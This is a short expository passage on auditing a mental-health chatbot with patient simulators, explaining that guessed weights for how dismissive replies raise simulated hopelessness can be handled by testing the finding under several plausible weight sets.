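The weights would be the hardest part to justify. None of these simulators has a rule for hopelessness that was fitted to real patients, so the designer would have to guess how much a dismissive sentence raises it. The reasons in the log would be exact, but they would depend on that guess. Until someone has suitable data, the engineer could run the audit with several plausible sets of weights. A finding that the chatbot raises hopelessness would not depend on any one guess if it held under every set. If it held under only one, the engineer should look for evidence about those weights before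 changing the chatbot.
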